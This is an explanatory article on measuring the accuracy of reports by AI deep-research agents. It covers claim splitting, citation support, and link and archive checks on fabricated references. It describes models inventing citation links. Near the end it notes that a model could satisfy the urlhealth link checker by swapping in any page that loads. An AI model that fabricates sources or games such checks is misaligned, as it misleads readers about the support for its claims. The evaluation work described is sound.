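# Checking the factual correctness of reports written by AI research agents

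## What it means for a research report to be correct

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web repeatedly, reads the pages it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. People use these agents for work they once gave to analysts or research assistants, such as surveying an industry or reviewing the scientific literature. The reports look much like those written by people, with headings, figures and a conclusion. Researchers have begun to measure how much of the content is correct, but their published error rates differ widely, partly because "correct" can mean several things.

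*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces a research agent's basic procedure to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns a list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The agent repeats these actions and adds what it fetches to a pool of evidence. Once it stops, a language model writes the report from the question and the pool. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which the agent chooses at each step whether to plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise. The results of each step inform the next choice, so what the agent reads early on affects what it looks for later.

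Citations are links that should lead the reader to the support for each statement, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that they do. Language models also have knowledge from their training, and *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it hard to ensure that an answer relies only on the retrieved documents.

### Why there is no answer key

A grader can check an agent's answer to a short factual question against a reference answer, but a long report has no such reference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives this as the reason such reports are hard to evaluate. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One works through three demand scenarios and concludes that total demand could hold steady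 if higher spending per person offsets a shrinking population. The other divides the market into groups, with home care and delivery for older people who live alone and travel for active retirees. Both may do what the user asked, but a grader who used either one as the reference answer would mark the other down just for differing from it.

So graders usually check individual claims, meaning statements that evidence could show to be true or false. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average report contained between 25 and 87 checkable statements, depending on which of nine commercial systems wrote it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the number in a single report in the hundreds. Such counts depend on how finely one splits the text. *DeepFact* also reports that one difficult claim can take hours to check, because the evidence is scattered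 across several technical sources. Few people will do that for a whole report. Huang and colleagues gave their experts a sample of 40 claims per report, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had a language model make about 80,000 comparisons between a statement and a source, since human annotators would have cost too much.

### Existence, support and truth

Suppose a city starts charging drivers to enter its centre, and an agent writes a report on the results. The city's own count shows that traffic in the centre fell by 18% in the first year. The report gives that figure and links to a press release that the council issued on the day the charge began. The press release exists and the claim is true, but this is an unsupported citation because a document from the first day cannot support a figure for the whole year. It is also a misattributed citation, because a different source, the traffic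 count, does support the claim.

Further down, the report says that bus journeys rose by 31% and links to a newspaper article that gives the same figure. The bus company's figure was 13%, but the journalist had transposed the digits. The report's claim is therefore false, even though the agent cited its source faithfully.

The report also states, without a link, that the charge applies only on weekdays. This claim is true, but someone who audits only the citations won't check it.

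Checking a cited claim means asking whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. A source has to exist to support anything, so a fabricated link (an address or reference that never existed) fails the first two tests. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on either of them. For example, an agent can attach a fabricated link to a true sentence.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tests whether cited web addresses exist, which researchers building benchmarks of citation support had mostly taken for granted. Work on support itself goes back further. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, in which human annotators judge whether the underlying sources back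 what a model has written. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) study claim-citation pairs, each made up of one sentence and one passage that it cites, and do not address invented references.

DeepTRACE records citation and support separately, in two grids that each have a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first grid shows which sources each statement cites, and the second shows which sources support it. A citation is unsupported if its cell is marked in the first grid but not in the second. If another cell in the same row of the second grid is marked, the agent had a supporting source on its list but cited the wrong one.

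Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both object to checking only whether cited sources support a report's claims. Such an audit skips uncited claims, and it treats agreement with one text as agreement with the evidence as a whole, although that text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The objection seems right, but support is still worth checking. A citation lets readers check a claim for themselves, which they can't do if the link leads somewhere useless, even when the claim is true. Checking support also takes much less work, because the checker reads one source instead of searching a literature.

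Calling a claim true has to mean that the best available evidence supports it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their automated verifiers, like literature reviewers, can compare a claim with published findings but cannot run an experiment to settle it when those findings are missing or conflict.

### Supported, contradicted, inconclusive

Two verdicts are not enough, since a checker will often find nothing either way. Huang and colleagues use three for any sentence that makes a factual claim:

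- *Supported*: the sources cover every factual element of the sentence, any inference from them is valid, and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part.
- *Contradicted*: a reliable source refutes at least one part, and nothing equally strong supports that part.
- *Inconclusive*: no part is contradicted, but for at least one part the evidence is missing, too weak, or in conflict with no clear resolution.

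Opinions and vague speculation get no label. A sentence gets the worst label that any of its parts would get, so "the charge cut traffic by 18% and made the air cleaner" is labeled inconclusive if nobody measured air quality.

A score then depends on what one does with the inconclusive claims. Wang and colleagues, whose labels are Right, Wrong and Unknown, divide the right statements by all statements, so that an unknown costs a report as much as an error. In reports collected in August 2025, Perplexity's agent averaged 61.3 checkable statements, of which 36.2 were right, 9.1 wrong and 16.1 unknown. That gives a score of 59%. Leave out the unknowns and the same verdicts give 80%; count them all as true and they give 85%. Even the ranking can move. The agent built on Grok 4 scored slightly above the one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 61.8% to 60.7%, but without the unknowns the order flips,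 to 84.3% against 85.0%. (Neither gap is large enough to mean much.)

Counting unknown statements as errors penalizes a report whenever the evidence is behind a paywall or the checker searches badly. Leaving them out of the count lets an agent fill a report with claims that nobody can check without losing marks. The choice matters a lot here because unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones for all nine systems. Publishing the three counts separately, as this study did, at least lets readers choose which convention to apply.

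### Two numbers for a checker

Verdicts come from a checker, who may be a person or a program (a language model in this role is called an LLM judge), and checkers make mistakes. To find out how many, researchers compare the checker's verdicts with gold labels, the verdicts they treat as correct for the purpose of the test. Here are invented counts for 200 claim-citation pairs:

| Gold label | Checker accepts | Checker flags | Total |
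|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the claim | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Source does not support the claim | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Recall on supported claims is the share of good citations that the checker accepts, here 144 of 160, or 90%. The catch rate, also called specificity, is the share of bad citations that it flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Both measures also apply to a checker that judges whether claims are true, with true and false claims in place of good and bad citations.

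Overall accuracy in this example is 168 out of 200, or 84%, which is only four points better than the 80% a checker would score by accepting every citation and catching no bad ones. Accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad citations in the test, so Goo and colleagues report the two numbers separately.

In the table, the checker's estimate of the unsupported rate is exactly right, at 20%, only because its errors cancel out. It flags 40 of the 200 pairs, and 40 are bad, but 16 of its flags fall on good citations and it misses 16 bad ones. If only 10 of the 200 citations were bad, the same checker would flag 6 of those and 19 good ones, giving a rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 5%.

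In general, if *u* is the true unsupported share, *R* the recall on supported claims and *C* the catch rate, then

measured rate = *u* × *C* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *R*).

When bad citations are rare, the second term dominates, and most of the checker's flags are errors. Someone who knows *R* and *C* can solve for *u* and correct the figure if both values are the same for the new reports as they were in the test. That is a big assumption, since citations in a new field may be harder to judge. Goo and colleagues conclude that an unsupported-citation rate can be interpreted only alongside the checker and the protocol that produced it.

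### What a claim-by-claim check leaves out

A report on the traffic charge could mislead its reader even if every claim in it were true, every link held, and the checker were perfect.

A report might also omit something. For example, traffic on the ring road may have risen because drivers went around the centre, but the report never mentions the ring road. Checking each sentence won't catch this, because there is no sentence to mark wrong. To catch an omission, someone has to decide beforehand what a good report should contain. *DRBench Pro* (2026) does this with a set of criteria arranged as a tree of knowledge. A judge scores each report against the criteria, and the scores add up to measures of breadth and depth. The criteria provide part of the answer key that open-ended questions lack, but they could penalise a good report for taking an approach that nobody foresaw.

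A report can also cite its sources accurately but draw on an unrepresentative sample of the evidence, as *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out. The agent may have found eight studies of the charge and cited only the five favourable ones, or it may never have found the other three, since each search depends on what the earlier ones turned up. DeepTRACE includes a rough test for one-sidedness. On debate questions, a language model labels each statement as for, against or neutral, and an answer counts as one-sided unless it contains statements both for and against. The test is easy to apply, but an answer can pass by including one token objection, and an honest answer will fail where the evidence all points one way.

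Finally, true facts can lead readers to a false conclusion. Suppose fuel prices rose by a quarter in the year the charge began. If the report says the charge caused the whole 18% fall, a checker can test that claim. But if it only mentions the charge and the fall together and leaves out fuel prices, readers draw that conclusion themselves, and the checker has no sentence stating it to test.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this kind of failure. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, split each into its events, shuffled the events and had a language model turn them into a continuous story in the new order. The events stayed the same, but the new order suggested different causes and effects. In one example, a man's violence comes before a break-up in the true version, but the false version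 presents it as a reaction to the woman's outing with someone else.

The researchers then tested how well checkers could tell true summaries from shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect separation. FActScore, a well-known method that breaks a text into atomic claims (claims cut down to a single fact) and checks each alone, scored 50.5. Reading the text as a whole helped only somewhat, with the best language model reaching 64.2. The researchers' own method, which also checks the order of events, beat the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. The result shows that a checker can verify every fact and still miss that the story is wrong. It does not show how often research agents mislead in this way, because the researchers altered these stories on purpose.

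Some studies of research reports check links, which shows only whether the cited sources exist. Others open the cited page to check whether it supports the claim, which covers only claims that have a citation. Studies that search the wider web and the scientific literature come closest to testing whether claims are true, and they can also cover uncited claims. Tests of human experts and LLM judges don't measure existence, support or truth directly, but they indicate how far to trust the other studies' results.

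## Splitting a report into claims that can be checked

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four commercial agents write investment reports on large American companies and then checked the citations. One report states that in February 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace practices and closed its investigation. The citation leads to the CMA's own page on the case, where the timetable entry for 3 November reads "CMA commitments decision published and investigation closed". The quoted entry gives no year, but the month alone is enough to show that the report has the date wrong.

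Most of the rest is right, since there was an investigation into Amazon's marketplace and it ended with commitments. An audit could record one error, two errors, or one error among several correct facts, depending on how the checker divided the sentence before opening the page. The worked example below shows that reasonable ways of dividing it give scores from 0% to 75%.

### From text to claims

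Most methods follow the same steps, although some merge or skip a few. A program first splits the text into sentences. That works for ordinary prose, but research reports also contain tables. In one report that Haque and colleagues print, a table cell reads 128.7, and a reader needs the row and column labels to know that this is a company's 2022 revenue in billions of dollars.

The checker then drops anything that evidence could not confirm or refute. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use a crude version of this step, in which a language model copies out every sentence unchanged and marks it as a core statement or as filler, such as an introduction. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method called Claimify that can also remove part of a sentence. If the agent had written that the CMA "wisely" accepted the commitments,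 Claimify's language model should remove "wisely" and keep the claim that the CMA accepted them.

People don't find it easy to tell which sentences contain factual claims. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark whether each of 6,490 sentences contained one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the annotators reached 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 in the final one, after discussing their disagreements.

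A strict filter can also leave very few statements to check. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, Google's agent averaged 23.9 statements per answer, of which 12.4% counted as relevant to the question. OpenAI's averaged 141.6, of which 87.5% counted as relevant. The researchers calculated the unsupported share from relevant statements alone, so they used about three statements per answer for Google's agent and 124 for OpenAI's.

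The next step is to restore missing context. If the report had said "the regulator closed the case that month", a checker who saw only those words would not know which regulator, case or month to look up. Claimify adds such details in square brackets, so the claim would read "the regulator [the UK CMA] closed the case [on Amazon's marketplace] that month [February 2024]". The brackets let the checker see which details were inferred, since these are less reliable than the agent's own words.

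When a sentence is split into claims, its scope is easier to lose than the referent of a pronoun. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith argues for government regulation as a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes regulating something else and then mark a true sentence false.

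The checker may then split the sentence into atomic claims. Finally, it attaches to each claim the citation meant to support it.

### From biographies to research reports

This procedure took its current form in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which dealt with much simpler texts. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted a list of atomic facts from each biography, human annotators corrected the list, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is

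number of atomic facts that the source supports ÷ number of atomic facts,

and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58%. The researchers also built an automated version, in which a program does both the cutting and the checking.

The score relies on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions and the same two steps of splitting text into facts and checking them. These assumptions fit research reports badly, because sources on a contested question conflict and some facts matter more than others. An investor, for example, cares more about the date a case closed than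 about the fact that Amazon has a marketplace.

Even biographies contain claims that nobody can check. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked unsupported in the output of Perplexity's search-based system. Five were subjective, often praise that the system had copied from Wikipedia without marking it as a quotation.

When Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024, they kept FActScore's method of splitting text and added some instructions. According to Metropolitansky and Larson, SAFE moved the restoring of context into a separate prompt, which can draw on the whole response. Wei and colleagues also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that a checker could handle subjects with no encyclopaedia article. *FactAlign* (2024) switched the search back to Wikipedia to save money. On its evaluation topics, its counts of supported facts still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93,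 but its counts of unsupported facts, which determine the error rate, correlated at 0.82.

SAFE still treated everything in a response as checkable. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) argues that most kinds of writing mix checkable statements with advice, opinion and other material that evidence can't settle. Its method, VeriScore, uses a single prompt to decide whether a sentence contains anything verifiable, restore its context and split it into claims. If the sentence contains nothing verifiable, the model returns no claims. Human evaluators judged the extracted claims more sensible than those of competing methods across eight writing tasks.

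VeriScore also changed the definition of a claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, explains that a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, together with the modifiers needed to identify it, such as its time and place. FActScore's definition could split "the CMA closed its investigation in February 2024" into two facts, the closure and its date, while VeriScore's keeps them together as one claim.

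Metropolitansky and Larson's main addition was to have Claimify skip sentences whose meaning is unclear. Before splitting a sentence into claims, its language model checks whether the sentence is ambiguous and, if so, whether readers with the context would agree on one meaning. Suppose the Amazon sentence had ended "accepted commitments and closed its investigation in February 2024". The date might apply to both events or only to the closure. If the context doesn't settle which, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This avoids checking a claim the agent never made, but it may also leave a mistake unchecked.

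They also proposed a way to test whether an extracted claim has enough context. A language model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, and the checker searches for evidence on both. Missing context counts as a fault if it changes the verdict. However, matching verdicts don't always show that the claim has enough context. For example, an extractor might reduce a sentence calling Stephen Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could confirm that claim with a page about another Miller who designs buildings.

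Claimify did better on these tests than the earlier methods, using 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, a search-based assistant, but the same researchers designed both the method and the tests. These answers are also shorter than a typical research report, where the words that define a sentence's scope may be several pages away.

Huang and colleagues' checker starts from a sentence exactly as the agent wrote it, without extracting claims, and reads the full report for context. It was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE on research reports.

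### How the unit changes the score

Here is the Amazon sentence split in four ways, with the timetable entry and the cited page's address as the evidence. A language model might well split it differently.

| Division | Units | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Two events, each with its date | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Five facts: commitments accepted; they concerned the marketplace; investigation closed; accepted in February 2024; closed in February 2024 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
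| The same facts, with the date counted once | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Every row uses the same report and evidence. The 0% in the first row is the useful figure for a reader deciding whether the sentence is safe to copy. The reader can also correctly conclude from the 75% in the last row that most of the content is sound.

Calling a unit atomic doesn't determine which row applies. Haque and colleagues call the claims they extracted with GPT-5 atomic, but the claim they print still contains both events and the date. Their checker gives it one verdict, so it fails as a whole.

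The gap between units grows with the number of facts in a sentence. Suppose each fact has a 95% chance of being right and a sentence holds four facts whose errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so 18.5% of sentences contain an error. One auditor could report an error rate of 5% and another 18.5% for the same text, and both would be correct. In general, with *k* facts per sentence and a probability *p* that each is right,

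share of sentences with an error = 1 − *p*ᵏ.

Four facts per sentence is realistic, since Min and colleagues counted 4.4 in biographies written by ChatGPT. It is less realistic to assume that errors are independent. The share of sentences containing an error would be only 5% if every sentence were either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 20% if no sentence contained more than one error. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the top of that range.

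Min and colleagues' data suggest that errors cluster. ChatGPT got 58% of its facts right. If errors were independent, more than 80% of four-fact sentences would mix supported and unsupported facts, but the annotators found a mixture in only 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. Part of the gap exists because some sentences hold just one or two facts. The model also did far better on famous people than on obscure ones, so whole biographies tended to be mostly right or mostly wrong, which explains another part. The formula is therefore unsuitable for converting a published atomic rate into a sentence rate, although it gives a good idea of how far apart the two can be.

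The same study shows that the choice of unit can change comparisons between scores as well as the scores themselves. Perplexity's system did worse on obscure people than on well-known ones, with a drop of 50% when counting atomic facts and 64% when counting sentences. In another example, two biographies score 66.7% and 10.0% by atomic facts, but both score zero under a rule that every part must be supported.

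Splitting a report into smaller claims doesn't reliably improve fact-checking. Metropolitansky and Larson cite earlier experiments in which the choice of decomposition method affected fact-checking performance, but making claims more atomic didn't consistently improve it. They therefore left atomicity out of their own tests.

### Whole sentences or atomic claims

Huang and colleagues favor checking whole sentences mostly because splitting them adds noise. Each time a language model splits a sentence, it may drop a qualifier or attach a date to the wrong event, and the checker then evaluates something the agent didn't write. Under their worst-part rule, the Amazon sentence counts as contradicted without anyone listing its parts. Keeping the original wording also allows later checkers to use the same test items, however those checkers work.

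Another problem with atomic claims is that there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It splits into one claim per state, but someone could also extract "at least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". Such facts are nearly always true, so including them raises the score. Adding "the CMA is a British authority" and "Amazon runs a marketplace" to the five facts in the table would raise the Amazon sentence's score from 60% to 71% without any change to the report.

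Min and colleagues, however, point out that a single verdict on a sentence doesn't show how much of it is true. A sentence with one wrong date gets the same mark as one that is entirely invented. Some researchers add a label for partial support, but Min and colleagues argue that this label is subjective and can lead to low agreement between annotators. Sentence scores also depend on how many facts the agent puts in each sentence. At 95% accuracy per fact, an agent that writes four facts per sentence has errors in 18.5% of its sentences, while an agent that writes each fact as a separate sentence has errors in 5%.

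For research reports, the sentence seems the better unit for counting, because two auditors can agree on how many sentences a report contains. The atomic claim is better for explaining a verdict, because whoever corrects the report needs to know which detail is wrong, such as a date. Huang and colleagues partly combine these advantages by publishing a written rationale with each sentence's label.

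An extractor can miss claims whatever unit it uses. Haque and colleagues' extractor found an average of 23.4 claims in each OpenAI report modelled on one firm's research. They print the first page of one such report, on Apple. That page has 15 numbered citations, and most of the report's dozen sections come after it, so 23 claims seem too few to cover the whole document. If the extractor finds some kinds of claim more readily than others, such as those with figures, the resulting rate describes those claims rather than the report.

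### Attaching the citations

Checking citation support also requires deciding which words each citation covers. Haque and colleagues leave this to the language model that extracts the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a parser, a program that works from the formatting of the text. Research agents usually write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and lists, and the parser turns this into a tree in which each citation is a separate node. It recognises inline links, footnotes, bare web addresses and numbered references, and expands a range such as 1–3 into three citations. It then merges duplicate addresses, splits the text into sentences and pairs sentences with citations. Because no language model is used, the same report should produce the same pairs every time.

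The pairing follows a rule that Onweller and colleagues call backward attribution, in which a citation at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it. They adopted it because agents often put one reference after several related statements, as human writers do when a paragraph draws on one source.

The rule can also create errors that the agent didn't make. Suppose the Amazon sentence had the right date and came at the end of this passage: "Amazon is the largest online retailer in Britain. Many small firms depend on it for most of their sales. In November, the CMA accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation." The only citation follows the last sentence and links to the CMA's case page. Backward attribution pairs all three sentences with that page. If the page doesn't mention Amazon's rank among retailers or small firms' sales, the first two pairs fail,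 because Onweller and colleagues' LLM judge gives a zero whether the source contradicts a fact or just doesn't include it. The report gets 33% for citation support, although the agent may have meant the link to cover only the last sentence.

The same passage scores 100% if a citation covers only the sentence it appears in. But if the agent meant the link to cover all three sentences, this rule leaves two unsupported statements unchecked. It is often impossible to tell from the text alone which the agent meant.

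A sentence with several citations can fail a check even when its sources together support all of it. Suppose the agent took the CMA's decision from one page and its date from another, and cited both. Onweller and colleagues judge each sentence-source pair separately, so a strict judge would fail both pairs because neither page contains everything in the sentence. Splitting the sentence into atomic claims would help only if the checker knew which citation belonged to which part, and a pair of links at the end of a sentence doesn't show that.

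Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' support grid avoids some of these difficulties, because an uncited background sentence counts as supported if any source on the list backs it. However, their judge is given only one document and one sentence, without the rest of the report, so it isn't told which regulator, case or month a sentence like "the regulator closed the case that month" refers to. The judge labels support as "full", "partial" or "none", but the grid records only yes or no. For the Amazon sentence, the verdict could depend entirely on whether "partial" counts as yes or no.

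Onweller and colleagues report that between 24% and 77% of citations passed their factual check, depending on the model, and backward attribution may account for some of the failures. They could find out how many by recalculating the rates without the pairs that the rule added, which would take no new judgements, but they don't report that comparison.

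## Evidence from link checks on whether cited sources exist

Checking whether a cited source exists takes fewer resources than any other check, because a short program can do it without a language model. The program requests the cited address and reads the status code that the server returns. A code of 200 means the server returned a page, and 404 means it found nothing at that address.

A 404 doesn't show that the agent invented the link, because real pages disappear too. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center study in which 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later. The program therefore looks for the dead address in the Archive's Wayback Machine, a collection of saved web pages that goes back to 1996. If it finds a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale; otherwise, the agent may have invented the address.

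In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch apply this check to commercial systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead. The researchers call a dead link hallucinated if it has no archived copy, and 3% to 13% of links met that definition.

### Paywalls, blocked programs and references without links

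Many websites block requests from programs, usually with the code 403. Academic publishers do this so often that 403 replies made up between 6.6% and 17.0% of the links in one of Rao and colleagues' two tests, depending on the model. The researchers did not count these links as dead. To check this decision, they used an automated web browser, which looks more like a human visitor, to reopen 600 links that had given unclear replies. Of the 383 that had returned a 403, 99.7% led to a site that was still running.

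However, only 16% of the 383 displayed the page, while 84% stopped at a paywall or a similar block. A paywall shows that the publisher's site works, but not that it has the cited article. If a site blocks automated requests before checking whether the page exists, an invented address returns the same 403 error as a real one.

Invented links can also pass the check because some sites respond to a wrong address with their home page, or with an error message sent under status code 200, which means success. A program that checks only the status code will count such a link as working.

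References to scientific papers often have no link, so checkers look for the paper in databases. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit, published as a letter in *The Lancet*, that checked references in biomedical papers. The auditors took each reference's identifier, a number that should lead to one specific paper, and compared the record for that number with the reference. If the two didn't match, they searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a reference as fabricated if none of these listed the paper, and as an error if the paper existed under a different identifier.

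A reference with the wrong year or a garbled author name may still point to a real paper. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* therefore separates inaccurate references, where the paper exists but some details are wrong, from hallucinated ones, where nobody could find the paper. Sorting references this way takes some judgement. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers initially agreed on only 81% of the references. They coded any article they couldn't retrieve as fabricated, although a real article may be missing from the databases.

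### Rates for agents and search models

Rao and colleagues' first test used DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. Its creators had already collected outputs from 23 systems, and Rao and colleagues analysed the links from ten. Two were deep-research agents, from Google and OpenAI, and eight were search models, which answer after a single round of searching.

| System | Links checked | Dead | Dead, no archived copy |
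|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Google's search models (2) | 4,042 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% |
| OpenAI's agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI's search models (4) | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% |
| Anthropic's search models (2) | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% |

These add up to 23,269 links, not the 53,090 in the paper's abstract, which seems to count all 23 systems. The researchers left out three systems because all their links were classified as hallucinated, which suggested that the systems hadn't really searched the web. That may be right, but the range of 3% to 13% therefore excludes the most extreme results.

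When Rao and colleagues pooled the links, 10.7% of the agents' links were dead with no copy, compared with 4.8% of the search models' links. They conclude that agents invent links more often. But almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which did much worse than Google's search models. OpenAI's agent did better than all four of OpenAI's search models. Two agents are too few to support a general conclusion about agents, even with many links from each.

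The number of links matters as well as the rate. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per task, of which about 15 were dead with no archived copy. OpenAI's agent gave an average of 41, including one or two such dead links.

Rao and colleagues suspect that agents blend parts of addresses they have seen into new ones that look plausible. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has opened. The researchers couldn't test either idea without access to the companies' systems. Both agents date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current versions. Some links may also have stopped working after the agent wrote the report but before they were checked.

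The second test used ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Three search models produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were dead. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and reached 17.4% for Claude's links on healthcare and medicine.

However, Rao and colleagues took these links from the data that each company's search tool returned, not from the text of the answers, so some may be pages that the model never cited. The results therefore partly measure how many dead pages the search tools return, which is a different problem from models inventing addresses.

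### Does a missing copy mean an invented link?

If a real page went offline before the Wayback Machine saved it, the check counts its address as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but don't estimate how often it happens. They still describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, mainly because they excluded many unclear replies from the count.

Their browser test casts some doubt on that description. The main check counted a link as dead if the connection failed, but when the researchers opened 65 such links in a browser, 52% led to a working site. Any link that led to a working site but had no archived copy would have counted as hallucinated.

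A rough calculation shows how much the archive's gaps could matter. Let *n* be the share of links that are dead with no copy, *s* the share that are dead with a copy, and *a* the share of real dead pages that the archive saved. Real pages that have died then make up *s*/*a* of all links, and a fraction 1 − *a* of those have no copy. If the archive has no copies of addresses that never existed,

invented share = *n* − *s* × (1 − *a*) / *a*.

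Applied to the two agents, this gives:

| Real dead pages with a copy (*a*) | Invented links, Google's agent | Invented links, OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 78% | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| 65% | 10.5% | 0% |

If the archive saved only about 65% of the dead pages that OpenAI's agent cited, the agent may have invented no links. The same could be true of Google's agent only if the archive saved as little as 28% of the dead pages that agent cited.

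The 78% in the table comes from *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012), which sampled 1,000 addresses from each of four sources. It found at least one saved copy for 78% of the addresses from search engines, but for only 35% of those from the link-shortening service Bitly. Agents find pages through search engines, so the 78% is probably more relevant. However, it is old and may be too high for this purpose, because most of the sampled pages were still live and the count included copies held by other archives and by the search engines themselves.

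The Internet Archive reports that the Wayback Machine has saved roughly 15% of otherwise vanished pages, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. The share was much higher among the pages OpenAI's agent cited, where 65% of dead links had an archived copy.

Gaps in the Internet Archive may grow as publishers try to keep their articles away from AI companies. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the *New York Times* blocks the archive's crawlers, the programs that save pages. The *Guardian* has taken steps to exclude itself from the archive's lookup services, so a dead link to a real *Guardian* article could look invented even if the archive has a copy. Searching other archives might not help much, because *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013) found that the Internet Archive's collection already included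 nearly everything in the others.

The lookup can also fail. The Wayback Machine may return the same empty reply whether it has no copy or temporarily can't reach one, according to doc-tools' online guide *Wayback machine*. The developers of lychee, an open-source link checker, note in their code that empty replies are common because the service is unreliable.

This could explain an odd result in Rao and colleagues' first test. OpenAI's four search models gave about 110 dead links in total, and the lookup found no archived copy of any of them. The researchers think the models may have written these addresses without relying on their search results. That is plausible, but a failure of the lookup service during those checks would produce the same pattern. Repeating the lookups on another day would help show which explanation is right.

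### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a tool that lets a model check its links before it gives a final answer. The tool labels each link live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. The researchers gave it to three search models on 435 of the ExpertQA questions and let them check and replace links over several rounds.

The paper reports that the share of dead links, including hallucinated ones, fell by a factor of between 6 and 79, to under 1% for every model. But its table of results gives different figures:

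| Model | Dead before | Dead after, in the text | Dead after, in the results table | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. By the table's figures, dead links fell by a factor of 7 to 10, still a large improvement. Some of the drop may come from a change in which links the researchers counted, since GPT-5.1 went from 46 links per question in the earlier test to 11 with the tool.

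Neither set of figures includes the unknown links. In the browser test, 11% of unknown links were dead. If the same share holds here, about 2% to 5% of links were still dead after correction.

The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. In a preliminary trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

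The experiment didn't include a deep-research agent or test whether the replacement links supported the claims. A model can satisfy urlhealth by swapping a dead link for any page that loads. Onweller and colleagues also count working links, but then compare each page with the claim.

### Invented references in published documents

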